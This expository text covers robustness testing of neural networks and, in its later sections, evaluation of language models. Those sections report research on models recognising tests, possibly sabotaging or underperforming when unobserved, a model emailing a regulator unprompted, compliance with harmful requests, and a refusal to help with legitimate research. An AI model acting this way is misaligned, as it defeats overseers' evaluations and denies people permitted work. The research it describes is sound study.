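Neither method would reveal on its own that the road-sign reader's training data contains no snowy signs. *RBT4DNN* would have no images to tune its generator for that requirement. Input Distribution Coverage would probably filter out snowy test images before measuring coverage, so a test set without snow could still reach 100%. The tester has to identify winter conditions from the declared domain and then photograph signs in snow.

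## Robustness testing beyond the ordinary inputs

A neural network that reads road signs may pass its functional tests in summer and winter but later have to deal with a cracked lens, a sticker across a sign or a sign from another continent. Robustness testing covers such inputs. But engineers in different fields mean different inputs when they talk about "robustness", so a claim that a network is robust means little without a definition of the term.

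### What the definitions cover

The IEEE's 1990 software engineering glossary defines robustness as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A square-root function that returns an error for −4 is robust in this sense. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, describe a later version for machine learning, which measures how much correctness a system loses when something disturbs it.

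Aviation also requires robustness tests. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, similarly defines robustness as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Normal-range tests use inputs expected under the requirements. Robustness tests use invalid values, failures in the source of an input, and problems such as a timer that runs past its maximum. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposes applying both kinds of test to machine-learning components without changing the approach, because developers would still write the high-level requirements in the traditional form.

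A requirement can specify exactly how a system must respond to an abnormal condition. *DesCert* (2022), a report on evidence for certifying software, gives the example of a drone that must hover for five seconds after losing its GPS signal for three seconds. If the signal returns while the drone is hovering, it resumes its mission. Otherwise, it flies to its last waypoint using only its motion sensors, then lands. A tester can switch off the signal and check each step.

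The ISO/IEC 24029 series of standards for neural networks defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and its first part concentrates on circumstances that affect the input data. A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, as well as external interference and harsh conditions. According to Wang and colleagues, the standards define the relationship between robustness and reliability inconsistently, since ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a part of reliability, while ISO/IEC 24028 makes reliability a part of robustness.

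Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean that small changes to an input should not change the answer. The digit reader example shows how much the choice of definition matters.

| Event at the digit reader | IEEE glossary and DO-178C | ISO/IEC 24029 | Stability under small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly blurred 5 | Only if the requirements treat blur as abnormal | Yes | Yes |
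| A 5 on grey paper | No, the makers promised to handle it | Yes, it differs from the training data | Usually not, most pixels change |
| A letter B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A blank frame from a dead camera | Yes | Yes | No |
| A frame that arrives late | Yes | Rarely, the series concentrates on input data | No |

A network that always classifies blank frames as "1" could pass every stability test but fail the first robustness test an aviation engineer would try.

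The ISO/IEC definition is the broadest, but nobody can test a model under "any circumstances". *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) therefore defines robustness relative to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance. A model is robust if none of those changes pushes its performance below the permitted level. The tolerance depends on the use, so a spam filter can be allowed to lose more accuracy than a tool that helps doctors make decisions.

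### The behaviour each kind of input calls for

What a tester should require depends mainly on whether the input can arise and whether it has a correct answer.

| Input | Required behaviour | Oracle | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly disturbed valid input | The same, correct answer | The label of the undisturbed input | Share of inputs the network still gets right |
| Covariate shift | A bounded loss of accuracy | Labels for the new inputs | Accuracy on shifted inputs divided by accuracy on ordinary ones |
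| Semantic shift | Reject the input or defer to a person | People's judgement that no answer fits | Share rejected, alongside the share of valid inputs wrongly rejected |
| Ambiguous input | Express uncertainty | The spread of answers from several people | Gap between that spread and the network's confidence |
| Sensor fault | Raise an alarm | The tester's record of the fault | Share of faults detected, delay and false alarms per hour |
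| Impossible input | None for the task, at most a safe failure | A list of permitted outputs | Number of crashes or forbidden outputs |

One measure of robustness to covariate shift is a network's accuracy on shifted inputs divided by its accuracy on in-distribution inputs. A network whose accuracy falls from 98% to 93.1% has a ratio of 0.95. A network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58.2% has a higher ratio, 0.97, although it makes far more errors on both kinds of input. A tester should therefore also set a minimum accuracy.

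Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two measures that use other networks for comparison. *Mean corruption error* divides a network's error rate by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the same kind and strength of disturbance, so that the hardest disturbances don't dominate the total. For example, an error rate of 20% where AlexNet's is 80% counts as 0.25. *Effective robustness* is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict. If networks with 76% accuracy on ordinary images typically get 64% on shifted ones, a network that gets 67% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

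For semantic shift, the tester needs both measures in the table because a network that rejected everything would handle letters and shirts perfectly.

For an ambiguous input, the tester can compare two sets of percentages. Suppose 60% of readers see the shape between 4 and 9 as a 4 and 40% see it as a 9. If the network gives a confidence of 0.62 to "4", 0.37 to "9" and 0.01 to the other digits, half the sum of the differences is

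½ × (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.03.

A network that gives 0.99 to "4" and 0.01 to "9" has a gap of 0.39. Both networks return "4", so a test that checked only the answer would not distinguish them.

### Local robustness and adversarial inputs

The requirement for slightly disturbed inputs is *local robustness*, which the proof tools discussed by Izza and Marques-Silva try to establish. A network f is locally robust at an input x for a distance ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The result depends on how the tester measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, L₀ is the number of pixels that change, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

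The formula for local robustness does not include the correct answer. A network that answers "5" to every image is locally robust everywhere, and a network that misreads a digit is still locally robust at that image if it misreads nearby images the same way. Testers therefore usually also require the network to classify the original image correctly.

In the usual formulation of an *adversarial input*, which Delseny and colleagues give, the attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the smallest change r such that

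f(x + r) = l.

For photographs, the change can be invisible to people. As with tests made by image generators, an error counts only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 784 pixel values by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and answers "5" if the total is above zero. An image with a total of 1.0 seems safely classified. But an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, can choose each direction to lower the total (assuming no pixel is already at its limit). The total falls by

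784 × 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 1.18,

which changes the answer. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by only √784 × 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 0.04. A network can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate the directions. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has to work them out from the network's answers or by attacking a similar network.

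#### How large ε can be

Increasing ε makes a robustness test stricter but not always better, because a large ε can include images whose true label is different. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an open handwritten 4 by 0.1 moves the image an L₂ distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and people can still read it as a 4. Turning eight black pixels white to close the top of the original 4 moves it √8 ≈ 2.83, and it now looks like a 9. To pass a local robustness test with ε = 3, a network has to classify both images as 4, so it must misclassify the 9.

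In general, the distance between two images with different correct answers limits how large ε can be. If the images are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each. A network that classifies both correctly cannot be locally robust at both for ε = d/2 or more, because it would have to give the halfway image two different answers.

With L∞ and ε = 0.5, this conflict affects every pair of digits. Any pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a perturbation can turn every image into the same uniform grey one. The test then requires the network to classify that grey image as different digits, even though it contains no digit and is outside the domain.

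A smaller ε avoids these problems but may leave out harmless changes. For example, moving a digit one pixel to the left greatly changes many pixel values, yet people hardly notice. Delseny and colleagues point out that analysts choose the distance measure, and that a good one is very hard to design for high-dimensional inputs. Many robustness tests therefore use named changes, such as rotation or blur, whose effects on the correct answer are easier to judge.

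### Traffic signs under changing conditions

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, an early study of this kind, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two networks that classify German traffic signs. They trained both on 39,209 images in 43 classes and tested them on another 12,630. The larger network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, reached 99.0% accuracy, while the smaller one, trained from scratch, reached 97.4%. During training, the researchers randomly cropped images, rotated them by up to 15 degrees and varied their colours slightly.

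The tests covered noise, changes to individual pixels, geometric changes such as rotation and scaling, and changes in colour and lighting. The researchers flipped a sign only if doing so left its class unchanged, since flipping an arrow can change its meaning. An image counted as robust to a type of change only if the network labelled every tested version correctly, and the robustness score was the share of robust images. A sign misclassified at even one tested angle up to 15 degrees therefore did not count as robust to rotation.

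Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. When a few pixels could change freely, more than a third of the images failed on the smaller network. When every pixel could change slightly, only about half the images were robust on the smaller network and almost none on the larger one.

So the network with the higher ordinary accuracy was far worse at withstanding small pixel changes. One likely reason is that its input was larger. It took images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers, while the smaller network took 3,072. As in the simplified classifier, many tiny changes can add up. Berghoff and colleagues suggest that differences in resolution and structure explain part of the variation between the networks, although their tests accounted for resolution.

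They also found that changes represented in the training images tended to cause fewer failures. High scores for rotations therefore do not show that either network could handle changes its developers had not thought of. When the researchers brightened some parts of a sign and darkened others, as uneven sunlight does, both networks were much less robust than when the brightness changed uniformly. Scores were also very low when signs had stickers of various sizes and positions, which are common in cities.

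Combining two changes usually lowered the score further. In one example, the score was 94.7% for moving the sign within the image, 93.0% for scaling it, and 85.5% for doing both. At most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the images failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% failed only when the two changes occurred together.

These networks are now several years old, and Berghoff and colleagues trained them with limited resources. They expected the models in cars to be more robust on average. The scores are weak evidence about current systems, but testers can still use the same procedure, including inspecting the failures. For the smaller network, this step identified direct sunlight and very low brightness as conditions for which developers could collect more training images.

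### Combinations of blur, brightness and zoom

The number of tests grows quickly when testers combine changes. *TestifAI*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, reduces the work by running the simpler combinations and predicting the rest. Its main experiment on handwritten digits used brightness, zoom and motion blur, each at six levels from 0 (no change) to 5 (strongest), which gives 6³ = 216 tests.

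| Changes applied at once | Number of tests | Run or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Run |
| One | 15 | Run |
| Two | 75 | Run |
| Three | 125 | Predicted |

The score for each test is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at exactly those levels. If a tester rotates ten signs to each of ten angles and the network misreads each sign at one angle, none of the signs is robust by the traffic-sign study's score, but the average *TestifAI* score is 90%. The traffic-sign score suits a user who needs every sign to be safe across a range of conditions, while the *TestifAI* score measures how often the network is right under them.

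If the changes acted independently, a tester could predict their combined effect by multiplying their scores. In the paper's example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three separate changes give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three. The rule must be corrected if the network already makes errors on ordinary images. The driving network in the study was 82.2% accurate on ordinary images, so two harmless changes would each score 0.822. Multiplying those scores would predict 0.676, even though neither change reduces accuracy. Dividing each score by the ordinary accuracy before multiplying, then multiplying the result by that accuracy, corrects the prediction.

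For its main results, *TestifAI* trains a random forest on the outcomes of the simpler tests instead of assuming independence, so the forest can learn how pairs of changes interact. The program also runs each test on batches of images and stops once the estimates settle. Testing all 216 combinations on 10,000 digits would take 2.16 million runs of the network. Predicting the combinations of three changes reduced this to about 900,000, and stopping early reduced it to about 590,000.

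The experiments covered digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. Across all five tasks, more than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones. This figure includes the simpler tests that the forest was trained on, which should be easier to predict. A harder check used the 27 tests in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which were in the training data. The largest error in their average score on any task was 0.109, so the paper's main figure of less than 7% aggregate error does not hold for every part of the test space.

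With four changes there are 6⁴ = 1,296 tests, of which only 171 involve two changes or fewer. Predictions from those 171 tests were about as accurate as the predictions with three changes. But the method assumes that most interactions can be found by testing pairs. If blur, zoom and brightness caused a failure only when all three occurred together, the simpler tests would miss it. Testers who suspect such an interaction can add some combinations of three changes, which improved the predictions for four.

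#### When the disturbed image is no longer valid

Several mild changes can combine to make an image unreadable. To separate these cases from genuine failures of the network, *TestifAI* uses the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the features of a set of disturbed images with those of the originals. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. The researchers inspected driving scenes and judged that values up to about 0.06 generally indicated valid images.

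The strength of the changes alone does not determine whether an image is still valid. In the driving test, the combinations of levels (1, 1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5, 0) both add up to 10, but the first had a KID of about 0.04 and produced a probably valid image, while the second had a KID of 0.088 and produced a probably invalid one. KID does not fully determine validity either. In the small photographs, some images remained recognisable and others did not at the same KID. This is expected, because KID describes a whole set of images and cannot show which individual ones people can still read.

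All three changes occur together in 125 of the 216 tests (58%), so an average over all the combinations needs to be weighted by the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use. *TestifAI* lets users select a region, such as low blur with high brightness, to examine the conditions they expect to meet.

### Fog inside and outside the domain

Fog is a disturbance in many robustness tests, but it can also be an ordinary operating condition. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their declared domain requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain. They added artificial fog, brightness changes, two kinds of blur, and noise to the test images, each at three strengths, which produced 33,180 images from the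 original 2,212.

For this detector, an aircraft flying into fog has left the domain, and the system should reject the image. If a car's makers promise that it can drive in fog, then fog belongs in the functional tests, with the same kind of accuracy requirement as sunshine. A third maker might declare only clear weather but add a robustness requirement that accuracy fall by no more than five percentage points in light fog, in case the forecast is wrong.

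The boundary can also fall at a certain density of fog. If a road-sign reader's domain includes visibility down to 200 metres, reading a sign correctly when visibility is 300 metres is a functional requirement. When visibility is 100 metres, the system should hand over to the driver.

Authors can classify the same test differently without disagreeing about the network. Ben Braiek and Khomh use signs in severe snow as an example of robustness to natural changes, when the training images come from a place with little snow. Ghamizi and colleagues would count performance on a slightly different distribution like this one as generalization, which they treat as a functional property. A tester can avoid this confusion by reporting the declared domain and the training conditions with each result.

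Checking the domain at runtime may require information that the image does not contain. The landing detector's domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angles with permitted ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It cannot detect the artificial fog, because the data contain no weather readings and the fog does not change the position. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) in the detector's original training set met the position and angle limits. Dario and colleagues removed the rest, which were outside the domain, before training.

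### Monitoring for errors or for unfamiliar inputs

Many runtime monitors reject inputs that look unlike the training data. Guerin et al. argue that this is the wrong goal, because a monitor exists to stop wrong answers from reaching the rest of the system. They define a network's *scope* as the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects every other one. The set depends on the network, so the perfect monitor for one network may be wrong for another trained on the same data.

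Ideally, an OOD detector would reject exactly those inputs that the network gets wrong. In practice, it accepts some familiar inputs that the network misreads and rejects some unfamiliar ones that the network handles well. In one example, brightening a set of photographs reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. If a tester labels the whole set OOD, a detector that follows the labels perfectly will mostly reject photographs that the network classifies correctly.

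Guerin et al. tested how much this matters with three image collections. They paired each with three sets of foreign objects, three sets of images with changed brightness, blur or resolution, and three sets of adversarial images. This gave 27 OOD data sets, and they used two networks with each. Because they knew which images were labelled OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and calculate its recall (here the share of the network's errors that it rejected) and its precision (the share of rejected inputs that the network had got wrong).

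For foreign objects, precision was 1 because a network cannot correctly classify an object outside its set of answers. But median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases even a perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for the other two groups, and precision was also considerably lower.

The recall figures depend on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 500 of 10,000 ordinary images, and a tester adds 10,000 images of foreign objects. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the tester adds only 100 images of foreign objects, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. In use, where foreign objects may be rare, OOD detection could miss a much larger share of the errors than in these experiments.

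Which monitor looked best also depended on the goal. Guerin et al. compared six monitors across the 54 combinations of data set and network. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boundaries around the internal values that the network produced during training. It clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out in the same way on OOD detection.

Leaving out training images that the network had misclassified improved this monitor. One network got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but such images can be far from the others and stretch the boundaries. Removing them raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain was consistent across the data sets.

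Other researchers have proposed or adopted the same goal. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) recommends accepting an input if the model's prediction matches what people expect and rejecting it otherwise. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are OOD.

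#### Correct answers by luck

The main objection to judging a monitor only by the network's errors is that a correct answer to an unfamiliar input may be luck. According to *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), outputs on out-of-distribution inputs can be arbitrarily bad without further assumptions about the model. A network that guessed at random among ten digits would still be right about 10% of the time, and the monitor would be penalised for rejecting those correct guesses, although nobody should rely on them.

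*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal features do not include the meaningful ones that its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid. The paper calls inputs that fail this test "out-of-model-scope", a term that Guerin et al. use for inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network correctly finds the runway without those features, the monitor should discard the answer under the paper's definition but accept it under Guerin et al.'s.

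The objection is stronger for single inputs than for whole groups. A network with ten possible answers that is right on more than 80% of brightened photographs is not guessing, and rejecting all of those photographs would discard mostly correct answers. Testers can measure the network's accuracy on each kind of unfamiliar input by labelling a large enough sample. They cannot do this for kinds of input that nobody has foreseen, which is a reason to use a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs even without a count of past errors on them.

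Dario and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the original argument, now use both approaches. Their landing system first checks the declared domain, then compares the image's brightness, saturation and other simple properties with the training data. The network processes the image only after these checks, and a third monitor then checks the network's internal values for signs of an error. They set aside correct answers for inputs outside the domain, on the grounds that the network should never receive those inputs.

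Their measures do not entirely follow this rule. They count the wrong answers that a monitor catches, the wrong answers it misses and the right answers it discards. A monitor would therefore score worse for rejecting a foggy image in which the network had found the runway, even though the declared domain excludes fog. To be consistent with the domain, the measures would have to count that rejection as correct.

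The size of an error can also matter. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a method in which engineers first decide how large a network error the control system can tolerate. If an OOD detector predicts that the error will exceed that limit, the system switches to a safe fallback. An unfamiliar image need not trigger the fallback if the predicted error is small. However, because the prediction comes from an OOD detector, it could still miss a large error on a familiar-looking image.

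## Applying the categories to language models

A runway detector receives images from one camera, and its makers can list the positions and weather it has to handle. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, continue any text they are given, and their makers offer them for almost any task people can describe in words. Their testers have no list of permitted conditions, usually can't see the training data, and can rule out very few inputs.

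Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ⁿ = 10⁵ⁿ possible inputs of n tokens. For a message of 378 tokens, which is less than a page, there are 10¹⁸⁹⁰ possible inputs, more than the digit reader's 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but gibberish can occur in use because anyone can paste it into a chat window, unlike static at the digit reader.

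A few inputs remain impossible for a customer to produce. The tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time, so if it turns "refund" into one token, the model never receives that word as six single-letter tokens. A tester can create that input by sending token numbers directly to the model.

Developers of language models state the intended domain in product descriptions and usage policies, and the policies mostly list prohibited uses. A description such as "helps with writing and coding" doesn't make clear whether the model should handle a poem in Welsh. It also gives no parameters or ranges, so a tester can't divide the domain into bins and measure coverage.

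The policies do give testers some information about forbidden requests. An animal classifier has no output for "error", but a language model can write a refusal, and for some requests a refusal is the correct answer. A refusal can also be a functional failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing their test scenarios, and it declined to assist with research that involved deception.

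### Substitutes for the training distribution

A validator needs the training data or a good sample of it. Without either, testers can use dates, checks for copied test items, and samples of real use, each of which provides different information.

A model's training cut-off is the date of its latest training data. A news report from after that date can't have been in the data, provided the maker states the date correctly and hasn't trained the model further since. A correct answer about the report therefore can't come from having memorised it, although a model with web access may look it up. The report may still be in-distribution, because most news reports resemble earlier ones. Similarly, MNIST's test digits are in-distribution even though they are new to a network trained on the 60,000 training digits. The next model may be trained on the same report, in which case it could answer correctly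 from memory.

The opposite problem occurs when the model has already seen a test item in training. The item is then as close to the training data as an input can be, but the model may answer it from memory, so a right answer is weak evidence that it can answer new questions. Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses translations and rewordings. An outside tester can give the model the first half of an item and check whether it supplies the second half word for word. A model that does so has probably seen the item, but one that doesn't may still have learned the answer.

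Another check uses the order of the questions. Suppose a published file lists 500 questions in random order. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the file in its published order and in 999 shuffled orders. Because the published order is random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability if the model wasn't trained on the file. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, which many providers don't give, and it can miss a model that was trained on the questions separately.

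Comparing a test with samples of real use shows whether it resembles what people ask. This is a check of realism more than of whether the test matches the training distribution. The best-known public sample is WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 of them. About two-thirds of these had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A test that resembles WildChat may therefore be a poor match for long sessions in which a model edits files and runs programs. Developers have more recent conversations, but privacy concerns usually prevent them from sharing these with outside testers.

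### Questions about a refund policy

The domain is clearer when a company uses a general model for one task. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about its refund policy. Customers can return full-price goods for a refund within 30 days, but can only exchange sale goods. The shop promises answers in English and French. The entries on resemblance to the training data are guesses, because the shop doesn't have that data.

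| Input | In the intended domain? | Like the training data? | Able to arise? | Has a correct answer? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought full-price shoes 20 days ago. Can I get a refund?" | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, a refund | Functional |
| The same question, misspelt or rephrased | Yes | Probably | Yes | The same | Functional for customers' own wording, robustness for deliberate alterations |
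| The same question in French | Yes | Probably | Yes | The same | Functional |
| The same question in Tamil | No | Possibly | Yes | The same, though the shop hasn't promised it | Robustness |
| A request for a history essay | No | Probably | Yes | None about refunds | Robustness |
| A random token string | No | No | Yes, if somebody pastes it | None | Robustness |

The policy is the oracle for the ordinary question, but many replies are correct. "Yes, you have ten days left" and "You can still return them" should both pass, so the tester checks the decision and looks for false promises. Even the expected decision can be too narrow. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a test about airline bookings. The expected response was to refuse to change a basic economy ticket, because the airline doesn't allow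 it. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which Anthropic considered legitimate. An airline that disagreed would have to say so in its declaration.

Misspelt and rephrased questions correspond to the slightly altered images in local robustness tests, but the number of changed characters is a bad measure of the distance between two questions. Adding one zero turns "20 days" into "200 days" and reverses the correct decision, while a customer can reword the whole question without changing that decision. Testers can start from questions with known answers, write several versions of each and ask people to confirm that each version means the same as the original. The assistant passes if it makes the correct decision for every version.

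The correct response to the history essay request depends on the declaration. For a general-purpose model, the request is an ordinary functional test. The refund assistant runs on the same model and could probably write the essay well, but it should decline and explain what it can help with. A validator that compared the request with the model's training data would accept it even for the refund assistant.

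If the assistant receives the random string, it is acceptable for it to ask what the customer means, but promising a refund is a failure. Some strings only look random, because attackers can search for text that makes a model ignore its instructions. Security tests use such strings on the assumption that somebody is trying to manipulate the assistant.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Suppose the shop's testers write 500 questions with perfect spelling, one problem per message and the order number 12345. Real customers ramble, make mistakes and ask about two orders at once. The model's answers may depend on these differences. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

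*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a model's awareness of being tested could distort results. The model might behave well because somebody is checking, or badly because its actions have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

According to Li and colleagues, Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for *agentic* transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

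Needham and co-authors chose five questions based on their performance and cost on GPT-4.1, then used the same five for every model. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can work badly on another. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether an interaction was more likely to serve a practical task or to measure performance. For each model, they tried every set of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best set. A transcript's score is the share of questions in that set that the model answers with "evaluation".

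Twelve models distinguished 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models from the same company scored higher than older ones. These scores reflect not only recognition of tests but also a difference in format, since 24% of the test transcripts were agentic, compared with 44% of the real ones. Labeling every chat a test and every agentic transcript real would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

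Li and colleagues also found that models judged real transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, so changing the mix of sources can change which model appears most aware.

Format can also mislead testers who use *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes meant to detect evaluation awareness mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. The study used only linear probes and one fairly small model. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training a probe on pairs that separate layout from context recovers a genuine signal, so layout doesn't explain everything.

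### Realistic surroundings and plausible tasks

A test can look artificial because of its surroundings or because of the task itself. Souly and colleagues separated these two causes using Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by playing the users and supplying the results of tool calls. They modified Petri to imitate Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code in the imitation. They then asked models which of two transcripts came from a test.

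On these ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model asked could distinguish the test from real use. Their answers often cited the high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found, in tests of open-weight models (those anyone can download), that awareness of being tested depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario.

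A more realistic setting therefore can't fully disguise a test of something that rarely happens. Souly and colleagues point out that the model's suspicion would be less of a problem if the same tasks also occurred in use, because the model would then suspect a test there too. They found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

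In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests more convincing. At each step, Petri's simulator proposed four actions. A copy of the model under test criticised them, the simulator revised them twice, and the copy picked the one that looked most like real use. The researchers then showed the model a finished test and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

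| Model under test | Chose the ordinary Petri test | Chose the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The same model helped choose the actions and evaluated the outcome, much as Dola and colleagues' VAE both guided and checked their image search. This overlap is less of a problem here, because the tests are meant to seem realistic to that model. They might seem artificial to people or other models.

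The revisions also changed what the tests measured. Ordinary Petri tests often led GPT-5.5 to take drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The revised tests no longer created the situations that triggered this, and its score for concerning behaviour fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that the revised tests placed inside routine work, so its score rose. Greater realism can therefore raise or lower a failure rate even if the model would still act the same way in a given situation.

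### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it. In the refund example, the shop could check by giving the assistant 2,000 real requests that the policy doesn't allow, once unchanged and once with the customer's name replaced by "Test User". If the assistant wrongly granted 60 refunds in the first run and 20 in the second, and repeated runs gave similar numbers, the false name would be making it more careful. If it wrongly granted about 60 in both runs, the name would have no visible effect, even if the model could identify it as a sign of testing.

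Published experiments give mixed results on how much test awareness affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' internal values to increase or reduce test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

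Developers' own reports also differ. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend. Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report published with the model, that it voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

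These statements come from different models and tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Most of the experiments used English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) set out to compare matching requests in English and five Indic languages because earlier results might not hold in other languages. Similarly, a shop that tests its assistant only in English doesn't know whether the results hold for its French-speaking customers.

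Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply would mention a test. This mismatch doesn't prove that the models concealed their recognition of tests, because the probes may be reacting partly to layout, as in the format study.

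Training can make models more likely to mention that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show this rate rising from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such rates can affect whether a test is usable. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model said it was aware of being tested, which made the results unreliable.

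### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many artificial cues by starting from messages that people actually wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used software to remove identifying information from conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded the new model's replies to users in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

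They also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised each kind of material as a test. Separately, they checked its written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test and for *metagaming* (reasoning about how somebody will check or score the work).

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
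| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
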